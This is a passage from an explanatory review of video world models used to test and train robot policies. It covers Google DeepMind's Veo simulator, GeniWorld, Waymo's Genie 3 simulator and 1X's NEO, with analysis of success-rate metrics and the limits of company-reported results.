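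Researchers usually report two measures. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the predicted and real rates follow a straight line, and it is 1.00 for Simulator 1 and 0.92 for Simulator 2. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) covers only the order:

*MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|*

*R* is the real success rate, and for each policy *i* the maximum is taken over the policies *j* that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to *i*. Simulator 1 has an MMRV of 0. In Simulator 2, B and C each have a violation of 0.2, so the MMRV is 0.4/4 = 0.1. Neither measure reflects that Simulator 1 makes every policy look much worse than it is.

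It isn't a coincidence that order can survive such large errors. Let *p* be a policy's real success rate, *m* the share of its successes that the simulator turns into failures, and *f* the share of its failures that the simulator turns into successes. Then

*predicted rate = (1 − m)·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)·p*

If *m* and *f* are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, a better policy always gets a higher predicted rate. Simulator 1 meets this condition, with *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0, perhaps because the peach sometimes vanishes from the gripper. In Simulator 2, *m* and *f* depend on the policy. Policy C often closes its gripper just beside the peach, and the video shows a fifth of C's failures as successes. Policy B's grip hides the peach from the camera, and the peach disappears from the video in a fifth of B's successes.

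*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, defends testing policies in a world model because the predicted success rates can be useful for ranking them even when they don't match the real rates. However, developers usually want to test new policies, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

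### Gemini policies in a Veo simulator

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) describes an unusually broad test of the method. The researchers adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to continue a scene from one image and a sequence of robot poses. The robot, a two-armed ALOHA 2, has four cameras, and the researchers tiled their views into a single picture so that the model would generate them together.

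The team tested eight versions of a direct policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects, backgrounds and instructions to produce 80 combinations, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in other languages. Each policy started from the same image in the simulator as on the real robot, and people judged each eight-second generated video as a success or a failure. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments.

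The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low. The researchers report that generated objects appear from nowhere during contact and that small objects are particularly hard to simulate. Errors like these could easily make a simulated attempt fail when the real one would have succeeded. With 80 real trials, a success rate has a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points, so even tests on the real robot can't reliably distinguish two policies of nearly equal ability.

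The team then used an image editor to change the starting scenes and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables to check the predictions. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. These predictions agreed with the real trials (MMRV 0.06, correlation 0.86). The correlation is limited evidence because it rests on only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 7% of the time.

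The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it often reached for a more familiar banana. Identifying such causes doesn't require an accurate success rate, and neither does searching for dangerous behaviour. In one edited scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard. When the researchers recreated both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. They give examples rather than a rate, so it isn't clear how many predicted dangers would be false alarms or how many real ones the simulator would miss.

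### Later tests of the same kind

*ProWorld* (October 2026) is the closest successor, because policies run in it also react to the generated video. It predicts the robot's own position as well as the images. Many policies take that position as an input, and a simulator that doesn't predict it has to substitute the position given in the last command. When a real gripper closes on a peach, its fingers stop at the width of the peach. A policy that receives "fully closed" instead may act as if the gripper missed. ProWorld's training data also included failures, both from real policies and from a conventional simulator.

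*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates, and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.002. It compared six policies on the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 as the judge. But its world model made predictions from commands that the policies had already issued on real robots. Those commands contain hints about whether each attempt worked, because a policy that misses a peach, for example, will often reach for it again. A developer testing a new policy wouldn't have those recordings.

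How a world model is trained can greatly affect how closely its results match real ones. *Physical Canvas* (2026) ran three policies on four real tasks, with three batches of 20 scenes for each policy and task, and then inside two versions of one world model. Adding supervision of the physical state raised the average correlation between real and simulated results from 0.602 to 0.885.

Unlike the Veo simulator, most of these models seem to err towards optimism. *GigaWorld-1* reports that its baselines often overestimated success, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were, though with only five real trials for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) gives the most detail on these errors, measured against a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. Four policies supplied 240 sequences of commands, covering 24 combinations of policy,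 task and difficulty. For the baseline model, the best straight line was

*predicted = 0.919 · actual + 0.087*

On that line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91% of the time. The weaker the policy, the more it benefits from false successes. DreamTrue's own model had almost no overall bias (+0.42 points) because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled. That doesn't help a developer interested in one policy on one task, because the average error for a single combination was still 7.08 points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline. With ten sequences per combination, those errors amount to 17 and 31 miscounted successes in total.

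### Training on generated demonstrations

Developers can also use generated video to train a policy. In *GeniWorld*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for a two-armed robot that had to move a bowl, fold a towel, place a mug, and put a marker in a drawer. They had 25 real demonstrations of each task, all recorded on a tidy table.

GeniWorld draws the robot as it would look while carrying out the commands, and a video generator adds the rest of the scene. To make new demonstrations, the team edited a starting photograph, for instance by adding clutter or replacing a bowl. They either replayed recorded commands in the edited scene or had a person steer the robot inside the generated video, which responded about eight times a second. For each task, this produced 65 demonstrations with objects in new places and another 65 with more varied scenes.

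They trained the direct policy π0 with and without this data and tested each version on the real robot, with 80 trials per setting.

| Success on the real robot (%) | Real data only | Plus new positions | Plus new positions and varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real data | 72.5 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| Objects in new places | 37.5 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| Clutter on the table | 33.8 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
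| Unfamiliar objects | 30.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| Different lighting | 30.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 |
| Average | 40.8 | 51.0 | 69.0 |

Successes rose from 163 to 276 in 400 trials, far too large a difference to be chance. Nearly all of the gain came from the four unfamiliar settings. In familiar conditions the policy succeeded only 6 more times in 80 trials, which chance could explain. The policy improved mostly on the kinds of change that the added data contained. For example, adding only the varied scenes raised success with clutter to 63.8% but success with objects in new places to only 42.5%.

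Only part of the gain comes from the world model. The policy in the last column had 155 demonstrations per task instead of 25, and people steered the robot in some of the new ones. Gu and colleagues didn't train a policy on an equal number of real demonstrations, which would have been expensive. GeniWorld is meant to avoid that expense, but without the comparison nobody can say how many generated demonstrations are worth one real one.

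In *BWM* (2026), a policy trained on 25 generated demonstrations per task succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a policy trained on real data. The comparison covered only two tasks, adjusting a bottle and ringing a bell. Policies trained on data from six other generators succeeded between 14% and 58% of the time, so generated demonstrations can also be much worse than real ones.

A policy can instead practise by trial and error in generated video. *World-Gymnast* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge which generated attempts had succeeded. On three of four real-robot tasks, the resulting policies did better than policies that had practised in a conventional simulator. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared practice in two world models, using the same starting policy and the same amount of practice. Policies that practised in WorldSync, which was designed to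 follow commands more closely, had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those that practised in Ctrl-World. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so the lead on a single task is only 3 to 6 successes, but WorldSync was ahead on all four real-robot tasks.

### Waymo's simulated roads

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a world model as a simulator for its driving software. The model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive environments. Waymo uses it to simulate situations that its cars rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado, a flooded street, a vehicle going the wrong way or an elephant in the road. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company expects the simulations to help it expand to more markets.

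Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written prompt, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or send the car down a different route to explore what would have happened if a car that yielded had kept going. The model also generates lidar data, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars use. Ordinary video contains no lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to produce it.

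Waymo's announcement includes many sample scenes but no measurements of how closely they match reality or whether software that does well in them also does well on the road. The company could check the model against recorded drives, but it has the fewest recordings of the rare events for which the model is most useful. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by then. That mileage is some evidence of how well the driving software works, but very little evidence of how well the simulator works, because Waymo had only just announced it.

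### A video model at the controls of NEO

The robot maker 1X first used a world model as a simulator, to predict the success rates of different versions of a policy and choose among them. In January 2026, it described a version of the world model that controls its humanoid robot, NEO (1X, 2026). Given an image and an instruction, a 14-billion-parameter video model generates five seconds of NEO doing the task, and an inverse dynamics model turns the video into movements.

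The video model was trained first on internet video, then on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data, nearly all of it picking up and placing things. The inverse dynamics model needed another 400 hours of robot data, but that data could include random movements not tied to any task. 1X tested the system on tasks such as ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and watering a plant, with 30 trials of each. It had some success at most of them, but struggled with pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face.

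In 1X's tests, videos that showed a failure predicted the real outcome more reliably than videos that showed a success. When a video showed NEO failing, such as by picking up a whole box instead of pulling out one tissue, the real attempt almost never worked. But in some cases the video showed a success while the real hand stopped short of the object or went past it, which 1X attributes to weak depth perception.

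That suggests generating several videos and using the best. On the tissue task, success rose from 30% with one video to 45% with the best of eight. 1X doesn't give the number of trials for this comparison, but it can't have been the usual 30, since 45% of 30 isn't a whole number. With 20 trials, for example, the gain would be from six successes to nine.

NEO is also slow, taking 11 seconds on several processors to generate five seconds of video and another second to work out the movements. A robot that waited for each plan would stand still for 12 of every 17 seconds, and it can't correct a slipping grip halfway through a plan. These results are hard to reconcile with the company's press release, AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, in which a 1X researcher says users can "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action".

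### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model behind the best-known factory result of late 2026, on November 10. The announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), and the product page of the same name both call it a vision-language-action model, which makes it a direct policy. Google DeepMind doesn't present it as a model that predicts future frames. The label doesn't rule out training with predicted video or testing in a simulator like the one based on Veo, but without evidence that either contributed, the factory result doesn't support claims about world models.

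The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* on a trial at Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the whole job. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said a few weeks of further training improved the model a lot and that its performance fell only slightly when it moved to the real line.

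### What the company reports leave out

Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many trials the 96% covers, how long they took, or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the rate is almost certainly above 93%. The definition of a trial also matters. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a container that needs ten would be entirely right only about 66% of the time. It is also unclear whether the partners counted runs from the early days of the pilot or only from a good week at the end.

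It is also unclear how much people helped the robots. Both Chinese reports call the robot autonomous, but neither states how often someone untangled the brackets, restarted the robot or stepped in to prevent a mistake. A person may have contributed to NEO's 45% on the tissue task, because 1X says the best of the eight videos can be chosen by hand and leaves automating that choice to future work.

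Some failures are more serious than others. A robot that drops a bracket can pick up another, but one that puts the wrong bracket in a container may stop the line or, worse, cause a badly assembled car to be shipped. A single success rate doesn't distinguish the two. 1X at least describes its robot's typical mistakes, while Waymo's announcement contains no examples of unrealistic simulations.

None of the three companies reports a matched comparison that would show what prediction added, and most research benchmarks don't either. 1X came closest. It ran three versions of its own system 30 times per task on one robot. Leaving out the first-person video and the detailed captions made little difference to grabbing a bag of chips, the one familiar task, but only the full version ever managed to scrub a dish. The trials weren't blind, and every version planned by generating video, so they couldn't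 show whether generating video helps NEO. To find out, 1X could train a direct policy on the same robot data and human video, run it from the same starting positions, and have people score the results without knowing which system they were scoring.
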